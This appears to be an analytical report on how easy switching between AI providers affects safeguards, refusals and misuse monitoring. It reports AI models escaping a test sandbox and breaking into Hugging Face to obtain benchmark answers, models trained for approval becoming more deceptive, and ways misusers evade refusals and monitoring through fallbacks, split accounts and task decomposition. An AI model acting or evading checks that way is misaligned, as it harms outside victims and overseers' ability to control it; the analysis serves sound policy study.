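A customer who is burdened by a safeguard and gets little protection from it has a reason to move to a provider without it. A provider that expects this may weaken the safeguard before anyone leaves, so the pressure to do so could be strong even if few customers ever switch because of a safeguard.

### How the cost of leaving changes the provider's choice

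Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each worth $200 a year in profit. One safeguard saves the provider $40,000 a year in expected losses, such as claims from victims of misuse, but annoys each customer as much as a $50-a-year price increase would. A rival sells an equally good model at the same price without the safeguard. Customers leave if the annoyance exceeds their switching cost.

If switching costs range evenly from $0 to $500, the 10% of customers with a cost below $50 leave. The provider loses $20,000 in profit, so the safeguard still pays. If switching costs range evenly from $0 to $100, half of the customers leave. The provider then loses $100,000 and does better without the safeguard. The provider breaks even on the safeguard when the top of the range is $250, because 200 customers then leave and it loses $40,000 in profit.

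Harm to outsiders affects the provider's decision here only to the extent that the provider pays for it. Suppose misuse would cost strangers $400,000 a year and the courts make the provider pay a tenth of that, or $40,000. The safeguard is well worth the $50,000 of annoyance it causes, but the provider still drops it when switching is easy. The provider would keep the safeguard if it expected to pay more than $100,000. It would also keep the safeguard if its rival had the same one, because customers would gain nothing by leaving. This is the reasoning behind common minimum standards.

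The same reasoning applies to a safety failure that customers dislike as much as the annoyance. Suppose the provider can save $40,000 a year by skipping checks that prevent leaks of customers' files, while its rival performs them. The leaks cost each customer $50 a year on average. With switching costs of up to $500, the provider loses $20,000 in profit from departing customers, which is less than it saves. With switching costs of up to $100, it loses $100,000 and would do better to perform the checks. Easy switching therefore gives providers a stronger incentive to do what customers want. In this example, that protects customers against leaks but removes strangers' protection against misuse.

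The outcome also depends on how the annoyance is spread among customers. Suppose the same $50,000 falls on 50 customers, at $1,000 each. All 50 leave in either case, but the provider loses only $10,000 and keeps the safeguard. A filter that blocks the work of a few security firms is therefore more likely to survive than one that slows everybody down. This does not hold if those few firms bring in much of the revenue, which is possible in a market as concentrated as Ramp's data suggest.

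The provider could also make the filter more precise. If this cut the annoyance from $50 to $15 per customer, fewer customers would leave, and the provider would gain $14,000 a year when switching is hard and $70,000 when it is easy. So easy switching is a strong reason to build better filters. But when switching is easy, the provider could gain $60,000 a year by removing the filter, so it will choose the better filter only if the improvement costs less than $10,000 a year.

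### What a provider stands to lose

The example keeps each customer's value at $200 as switching gets easier, but competition would probably push that value down. In a simple model, two equal providers each charge all their customers one price, and each raises its price until the extra revenue no longer makes up for the customers it loses. If switching costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, each provider ends up with a profit per customer equal to that maximum. The annoying safeguard then costs a provider $50,000 whether the maximum is $500, where it drives away 100 customers worth $500 each, or $100, where it drives away 500 customers worth $100 each.

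In that market, easier switching does not change whether the safeguard is profitable, because more customers leave but each is worth less to the provider. The original example therefore better describes the months before prices adjust, or a market where providers do not compete hard on price.

The two effects no longer cancel out when a failure is bad enough to drive every customer away. A disaster that costs each customer $600 costs the provider $500,000 when switching is hard but only $100,000 when it is easy. Because easy switching cuts profits, it can leave a provider with less to lose from the most serious failures.

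The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler developed the general argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They considered goods whose quality buyers discover only after paying. A seller can save money for a while by cutting quality, but it then loses the buyers who find out. It has reason to keep quality up only if the future profits from those buyers are worth more than the saving. The price therefore has to stay above the cost of making a good product. If buyers push the price down to that cost, the seller loses this reason to keep quality up.

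A provider that makes a profit of $20 million a year is worth $200 million today at an interest rate of 10%, if that profit continues forever. Skipping some tests would save it $50 million but carry a 50% chance of a failure that drives every customer away. The expected loss is $100 million, so the provider runs the tests. If price competition cuts its profit to $5 million a year, the expected loss falls to $25 million, which is less than the $50 million it would save by skipping them.

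High profits normally attract new competitors, who undercut the price. Klein and Leffler argued that firms can instead compete away the extra profit by spending it on things that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as brand advertising. Firms can then compete and still have a reason to be careful. AI companies' spending fits this only partly, since a disgraced provider could still rent its data centres to a rival.

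This argument doesn't support strong lock-in. Profits make a provider careful only if customers would leave after a failure, and locked-in customers may not. A provider also can't keep raising prices, because at some point customers will do without AI. Beyond that point, more lock-in makes customers less likely to leave without increasing the profit the provider loses when one does. The incentive to be careful is probably strongest when leaving is possible but somewhat difficult.

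Even a very profitable provider has limited reason to prevent harm to others, because the harm costs it money only if it becomes public and customers, courts or regulators then react. A company also can't lose more than it has, so a catastrophe that does ten times that much damage is no worse for its shareholders than one that does just enough to bankrupt it.

### Banks with less to lose

Economists have studied this question at length in banking. Deposit insurance repays most depositors if their bank fails, so they have little reason to leave a reckless bank. Customers similarly have little reason to leave an AI provider whose model harms only strangers.

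American banks rarely failed in the decades after the Second World War, but many failed in the 1980s, although deposit insurance existed throughout. Michael Keeley, in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), argued that competition explained the change. Regulation had long restricted the opening of new banks and branches, which made a bank's licence valuable. Growing competition reduced that value, so owners had less reason to avoid risks that could lose them the licence. Keeley found that large banking companies with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that the depositors with money at risk considered them safer.

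This supports the argument from profits, but good management could produce both a high market value and low risk. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò also raised a theoretical objection in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), pointing out that borrowers, too, decide how risky a bank's loans are. A bank with few competitors charges high interest. A borrower who has to hand over most of the proceeds of a safe project may prefer a riskier one that could pay far more. Competition lowers the interest rate, so borrowers take fewer risks and the bank becomes safer.

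David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). Lower interest rates make borrowers more careful, but they also reduce the bank's income from borrowers who repay, and the bank needs that income to cover its losses on those who don't. In their model, new competitors can make banks safer when the market has few banks and riskier when it already has many.

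Deployers of AI models are a little like the borrowers. A deployer decides which tools an agent can use and how closely staff check its work. A deployer that pays less for the model has more profit to protect and more money for checking. Boyd and De Nicolò's reply is therefore most relevant to accidents that deployers can prevent, though in Tsoy's model a lower fee left deployers' safety investment unchanged. Keeley's argument is more relevant to dangers that only the provider can control, such as theft of the model's parameters or a model that escapes during training. Those include most catastrophic risks, so the banking evidence gives some reason for concern about providers with thin profits. But this is only an analogy, and regulators can require banks to hold capital against losses, which has no close equivalent in AI.

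### Racing to build a model and competing for customers

People who worry about competition in AI often picture a race to build a powerful system first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race between several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams on a scale from 0 to 1. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

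Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90% under complete enmity and 50% when enmity is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also add to the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing how capable everyone is, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to be less careful.

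Falling behind does less damage in a contest for customers than in the race model. A provider that loses 10% of its customers keeps the other 90% and can try to win back the lost ones next year, whereas second place in the race model is worth nothing if enmity is complete. But teams in the race model have a reason for care that a provider may lack, because the disaster harms the winner too. A provider whose model helps a fraudster may suffer no harm.

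The race model has no customers, so making it harder to leave a provider would not slow the race directly. But the race is connected to the competition for customers, because sales help pay for the next model. If customers can move within weeks, a provider that delays a release may lose revenue it needs to keep up. The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months, so even a short delay could matter there. With more lock-in, a provider could release late and still keep its customers.

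But lock-in could also speed up the race. If customers stay for years with the first provider they choose, companies have a strong reason to sign them up before finishing their safety work. Lock-in eases the pressure on a provider that already has customers but increases it on one still looking for them. By late 2026, many businesses in Ramp's data paid a provider and many still paid none, so both effects would be at work.

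### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain*, by El and Zou (2025), studies how competing for approval affects AI models themselves. The two Stanford researchers simulated markets for sales, elections and social media. A model wrote a sales pitch based on an Amazon product description, a campaign statement based on a political candidate's biography, or a social media post based on a news article. The researchers instructed it to stay truthful.

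For each item, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but each with a different biography, then commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on these responses in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 items per market for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the resulting messages for deception.

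The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Market | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
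| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different pairs of figures for sales and elections because it combines a gain from one training run with a change in deception from another. Within the same runs, deception rose in five of the six cases. One pitch for a watch case, for example, mentioned soft silicone, which was not in the product description. Populist rhetoric in elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also increased for both models.

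Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The 189% rise in social media disinformation that the abstract reports is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama became more popular on social media while deceiving less, so a model can gain popularity without deceiving more. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of with biographies, the trained models won at least as often in most comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation in sales still rose, but on average disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

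The researchers also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which matches the gain in the simulation. But neither the humans nor the simulated customers could buy the watch case, find out that it wasn't silicone and avoid the seller afterwards, so the experiment leaves out the punishment that Klein and Leffler's argument depends on. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can check facts and penalise made-up claims, might reduce the problem. The main comparison is also with untrained models, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the audience's preferences, may have caused some of the change.

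Each audience member could choose either version, so switching was in effect effortless. The audience rewarded persuasive writing but couldn't detect deception, so deception tended to rise. This suggests that the worked example needs a qualification. Easy switching gives a provider more reason to respond to what customers notice, so it may neglect even harm to its own customers if they can't see it.

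The researchers also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI refused because it doesn't allow training on election material. The two open-weight models had no such restriction. The safeguard inconvenienced researchers with a legitimate purpose, but anyone with a worse purpose could have used an open-weight model instead.

### Whether providers loosen safeguards when rivals do

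In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and what protections it requires before release. Before adjusting these requirements, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

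Under this clause, OpenAI could lower its requirements as soon as the rival's system was out, even if no customers had left. The reasoning is probably that a safeguard prevents less harm when a dangerous user can get the same help elsewhere. Easy switching makes that reasoning more persuasive, so it could weaken the public-interest case for a safeguard as well as the commercial one.

The conditions rule out a quiet change, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The promise to stay more protective probably means more protective than the rival, which offers limited reassurance because OpenAI's minimum would then depend on its least careful serious competitor. If several companies had the same clause, each could reasonably decide that its own small reduction added little to the total risk, but together the reductions could add a lot.

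The clause permits OpenAI to lower its requirements but does not show that it has done so. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework, classifying Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and requiring stronger safeguards for its release.

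Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also made allowance for competitors. Under the October 2024 version, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" and separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap.

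Anthropic also hoped for the opposite effect. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it hoped the original policy would start a "race to the top", in which other AI companies would introduce similar policies and have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Providers can respond to rivals by weakening or strengthening safeguards, so competitor clauses are weak evidence of which they will do. But the clauses do show that two leading companies considered the pressure to weaken safeguards serious enough to address in their own rules.

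### Holding back while rivals are close

Competitive pressure was not overwhelming in 2026, since two providers slowed down on their own that year. Constantin reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. Its monitoring had not covered the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach harmed an outsider, and OpenAI added safeguards even though its rivals were close behind.

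Anthropic went further in November. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's actions as first steps towards the laws Amodei wants for the whole industry.

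The two measures relate to different parts of the argument. The training delay sacrifices time in the race to build better models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The release pause affects customers more directly, because anyone who wants a stronger model than Anthropic now sells may have to get it from a rival, and easy switching makes them more likely to do so.

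Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's pause that a company can choose caution without being forced to. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the company had simply finished training one set of models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, such as moving researchers to safety work. By early December the announcement was only days old, so spending data could not yet show whether customers had left.

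Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Shareholders have a claim on profits many years away, so they may value a reputation for care more than six weeks of sales, which would fit Klein and Leffler's argument. But rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had also circulated over the weekend, and one morning's share price is weak evidence.

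Anthropic was also in a strong position. In Ramp's October figures, more American businesses paid it than paid OpenAI. The race model implies that a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is, and a company with many customers and a high share price has more to protect. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what a provider in fourth place would do, since it may have few profits to lose and much to gain by attracting customers who are tired of refusals.

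In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Altman had also raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, which Siddiqui thought might be hard to agree on. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards, saying that a company that holds back alone can fall behind and that its own pause had hurt it competitively, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both want common rules, which gives them a reason to emphasise how much a company loses by acting alone. Those losses can still be real, since customers have left over safeguards,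 as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom but believes a responsible company can counteract it. His main evidence comes from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so a race towards them would not be enough.

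Easy switching has the opposite effect in hiring from the one in the worked example. Skilled researchers can change employer easily, and many care about harm to strangers, so their freedom to leave strengthens safeguards that protect strangers. Whether customers' freedom to leave does the same depends on how many of them share that concern.

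## The case that spreading use over many providers weakens refusals and monitoring

Harm can increase even if no provider changes its safeguards, because people can take a refused request to another provider or divide a harmful project among several. Ordinary customers can also make harm harder to detect without meaning to, because each change of model interrupts the records used to notice problems.

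### What happens after a refusal

OpenRouter has an opt-in feature that lets a deployer list backup models for its requests. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the service tries the next model when the first is offline, has reached a usage limit, cannot fit the request or declines it on content-moderation grounds. In a guide to reliability, OpenRouter counts moderation refusals as failed requests, alongside outages, and suggests trying an unfiltered model. Deployers normally pay only for the attempt that succeeds.

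The gateway reacts to errors, such as the one a filter returns when it blocks a request, so it does not catch a refusal that a model writes as an ordinary reply. It treats that reply as an answer and delivers it to the user.

Anthropic also offers a fallback, but it decides where the request can go. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automated classifiers check every request to Fable, a highly capable series of Claude models. If a request appears to involve offensive hacking, risky biology or certain work on building advanced AI, it can go to a model in the less capable Opus series. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the change. The Opus model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. It also charges for certain refusals, which makes it more expensive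 to probe the safeguards by trial and error.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a weaker model, Opus 5, is used because it knows less about advanced biology than Fable 5 and so can't help a malicious user as much. The user may still get an answer, but from a model without the ability that made Fable 5 dangerous.

With Anthropic's fallback, the company that identified the danger also decides which models can take over. *Fallbacks*, a guide to testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that customers can choose only from the models Anthropic permits. With a gateway, the deployer chooses the backup models, probably with outages in mind, and may never consider how a backup will respond to requests the first model refuses.

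Someone determined to get a harmful answer doesn't need a gateway, because they can paste the request into another app. Automatic fallback probably adds more risk in ordinary applications, where users may reach a permissive model that the deployer included only to keep the service running.

### The most permissive model on the list

Suppose three models refuse a certain kind of harmful request 99%, 95% and 70% of the time, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all three refuse is

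0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.66

A request passed from one model to the next therefore gets an answer 34% of the time, compared with 1% for the first model alone. Most of the increase comes from the third model, which would answer 30% of requests on its own. Without it, the other two would answer about 6%. Making the first model refuse every time would only lower the total for all three to 33.5%.

Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, because models learn from similar data and most probably recognise the same blatant requests. If the stricter models refuse everything that the third one refuses, the chain answers 30% of requests. If the models have as few answered requests in common as possible, it answers 36%. Correlation therefore makes little difference when one model is much more permissive than the others.

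Whether models refuse the same requests matters much more when all the models are strict. If ten models each refuse 95% of harmful requests, and they all refuse the same ones, a person who tries all ten gets an answer 5% of the time. If their refusals are independent, that person gets an answer 40% of the time.

The same arithmetic explains why deployers want fallbacks. Suppose the three models wrongly refuse 10%, 5% and 2% of legitimate requests, again independently. All three would refuse only one legitimate request in 10,000. A company whose customers often get mistaken refusals has a good reason to add a second model, even if it has no interest in weakening safeguards.

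These figures count answers, and an answer from a weaker model may do less damage. *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher* (Swift, 2026) cites a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. A model's lower capability gives some protection against attacks that only the best models can carry out, but almost none against scam messages, which any model can write. Swift also estimates that the best closed models have stayed only three to six months ahead of open ones, so even the protection against difficult attacks may not last long.

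### When refusals stop the defenders

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how being able to try another model can help defenders. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had reduced their refusals to find out how much they could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

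When Hugging Face began investigating the attack, it did not yet know who the attacker was. It wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

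The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the credentials it referenced never left Hugging Face's systems.

The defenders benefited from having another model to turn to, and they would have been worse off if every model had refused the same things. But GLM-5.2 would presumably have read the same commands for an attacker. The incident also provides little evidence on whether refusals stop attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals in the models that carried out the attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

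A provider can instead check who its customers are and relax its safeguards for known defenders. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. That may have been too sweeping, since OpenAI was already inviting defenders to apply for a trusted access programme, and it added Hugging Face to the programme after the breach. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security work on its Opus models. These programmes are most useful to teams that enrol before an emergency. A team that changes provider has to get verified again, because its approval is tied to its account with the old provider.

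### Records that stay behind

A provider learns a lot from watching customers use its models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and catalogued 13,873 actions involving 482 techniques. Such records help investigators recognise an offender who returns under another name. Providers also adjust their detectors to real use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting its classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. Anthropic reported that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

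A good record with a provider can also help the customer. Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 partly by considering "account trust signals", which could mean fewer mistaken refusals for customers with long, clean histories. Those customers would lose this benefit by switching providers.

The deployer has its own logs, a list of known failures and a sense of what is normal. Staff who know that a model refuses one request in 250 will notice when it starts refusing one in 50. Fallbacks can make these records harder to interpret, even when one provider runs them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which Fable 5 flagged science questions as risky and handed them to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The handover appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so anyone who read only the answers could have credited one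 model with the other's work. UK AISI adds that when the second model answers, Anthropic's API doesn't report what kind of danger the first one detected.

Users also build up records, mainly in the memory of a chatbot they use often. Someone who told an assistant last week that they wanted to die may ask today how much of a medicine is dangerous. An assistant that remembers the earlier conversation has reason to treat the question as a possible emergency, while a new one may take it for ordinary curiosity. Memory can also help a provider's classifiers. Anthropic says its checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including memory.

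To see which safeguards remain after a swap, suppose a tutoring company has run its homework assistant on one provider's model for two years. Each request includes an anonymous code for the student, so the provider can trace misuse to a particular user. One weekend, the company moves the assistant to a rival's model through a gateway.

| Record | Who holds it | What happens after the move |
|---|---|---|
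| Warnings about six student codes that repeatedly asked for bomb-making instructions | Old provider | The new provider doesn't have them unless someone passes them on |
| Detectors adjusted to how students use the assistant | Old provider | The new provider starts with its general detectors |
| Logs of conversations | Tutoring company, if it saved copies | They remain available |
| A list of 60 questions the old model got wrong | Tutoring company | It remains useful as a test, but the new model may fail elsewhere |
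| A normal refusal rate of 0.4% | Tutoring company | It no longer shows what is normal |
| A note that a student mentioned self-harm | Old provider or tutoring company | It survives only if the company can read it and gives it to the new model |

Suppose the refusal rate rises to 1.5% in the new model's first week. Students may be misusing the assistant more, or the new model may be more cautious. The company can't tell which from the rate alone, and a real increase in misuse could go unnoticed for weeks because everyone expects the numbers to change.

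Upgrading to a new model from the same provider would also cause part of this loss, because the company would still need a new baseline and a new list of failures. But the provider would keep its warnings about the six students and could apply them to the new model. If the company moved to a rival, it would lose the benefit of those warnings too. Either swap may also need engineering work.

### How long it takes to trust a new model

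How long the deployer stays in the dark depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the deployer needs enough clean runs that a model with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

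0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995

Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

A team that reviews 500 runs a week needs six weeks to collect 3,000 clean runs. A company that changes models every quarter therefore spends nearly half of each 13-week quarter without the assurance it wants. If one run fails during the review, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same limit, which takes more than nine weeks. A company that divides its work among three models and wants the same assurance about each needs 9,000 clean runs, or 18 weeks of reviewing.

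The limit here is usually how fast chats can be reviewed, not how many there are. At Verint's volume of 5.3 million chats a month, 3,000 arrive in about 25 minutes. Automatic graders can check that many quickly, but people still have to find out how often the graders miss a failure. A deployer can do much of this work before the swap by running saved requests through the new model while the old one still serves customers. The six weeks then delay the swap but don't leave customers with a poorly understood model.

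Reviewing has a more basic limit when the harm is rare. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and few customers will use one model long enough to review that many. The provider is better placed to find such failures because it sees requests from all its customers. Spreading those customers over more providers gives each provider fewer requests to learn from, although the largest would still see enormous numbers.

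### Misuse spread over several models

Suppose a provider investigates any account that makes ten suspicious requests in a month. A person who makes 24 such requests to one provider, spaced evenly, reaches that limit in the second week. If the same person makes eight requests to each of three such providers, none of them investigates.

Dividing the requests across three accounts helps the person less when each request is suspicious enough to attract attention by itself. If each request has a 2% chance of attracting attention, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 60 will, however the person divides them. But the resulting ban closes only one of the three accounts.

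OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it was "increasingly" finding people who use several models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other companies' models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a clearer case of someone continuing after a refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and the use of locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI did not establish which model, if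 any, had helped plan this campaign.

The refusal therefore did not stop the operation, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. The campaign doesn't appear to have achieved much. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had no more than four views each, and by the user's count, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Safeguards outside the AI companies can still limit harm after a refusal fails to stop an operation.

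Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several more cases from the months up to August 2026. A Chinese researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a model on a private network while also using Claude. A person in Bangladesh used Claude to write false political news and image prompts. Claude doesn't generate images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models.

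These people used several models for different reasons, and only some did so because of refusals. The Bangladeshi operator needed pictures that Claude couldn't make, and a military researcher may want a private model for secrecy. Some people with access to private models still use hosted ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that relied on ChatGPT despite China's supply of open-weight models. OpenAI could not determine why.

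Someone can divide up a project even with a single provider. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. An Iranian malware developer used free accounts in 16 organisations, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But according to Anthropic, its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic could connect the accounts afterwards because it had records of them all. If the developer had used 16 providers, no single company would have had those records.

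Published cases give little indication of how often people spread misuse over several providers, because providers can report only the people they catch, and those who do it most successfully are the least likely to be caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open-weight models to avoid monitoring.

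Making models harder to swap probably would not stop determined offenders either. They can open accounts with several providers or use downloaded models, even if a bank can't easily move its complaints system. Lock-in would do more to preserve the records that providers and deployers build up about ordinary use. That could still protect outsiders, since some misuse comes from users of ordinary applications, but the benefit is smaller than the cases of espionage and propaganda might suggest.

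### Keeping the records together

Deployers can keep many of these records themselves. If a company stores its logs, tests and user histories in its own gateway, they survive a change of provider. The UK AI Security Institute says its testing software records which model the tester requested, which one answered and how often a fallback occurred, which shows that basic record-keeping is practical. Each OpenRouter response also includes the name of the model that produced it.

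A gateway handles every attempt to answer a request, so it could flag a user whom one model after another refuses, which no provider can do. But the deployer would have to want this and treat repeated refusals as a possible warning, not just a reliability problem. Few of the developers in Kim's sample of model migrations even mentioned a test suite, so many deployers may not do the extra work voluntarily. A deployer's gateway also can't detect what the same person does in other applications.

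The access keys that a gateway holds attract thieves. Anthropic found attackers stealing them from services that used LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. Stolen keys are valuable partly because any misuse appears to come from the rightful owner. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. A deployer that moves all its monitoring into a gateway therefore has to protect the gateway as carefully as the systems that hold its customers' data.

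Some customers also have good reasons not to leave records with a provider. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private test questions. Hugging Face was glad to keep stolen credentials on its own computers. A provider that keeps more records can detect more, but it may lose some of its most careful customers.

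Changing models can also improve monitoring. Staff get used to a model's mistakes and may stop reporting the ones they know how to work around. A new model that behaves differently can make them look again. If a deployer runs 3,000 saved requests through both models and they disagree on 4%, its staff can read those 120 cases closely and may find mistakes by the old model that they had missed. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make, but it finds others with far less reading than a full review.

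Using more providers can also create more chances to catch a misuse campaign, if the providers warn one another. Suppose three providers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing the campaign from the part they see. At least one of them will notice it 66% of the time. If that provider warns the others, the campaign may be easier to stop than if one company had seen all of it and had a 50% chance of noticing. Without a warning, the campaign can continue through the accounts with the other two providers.

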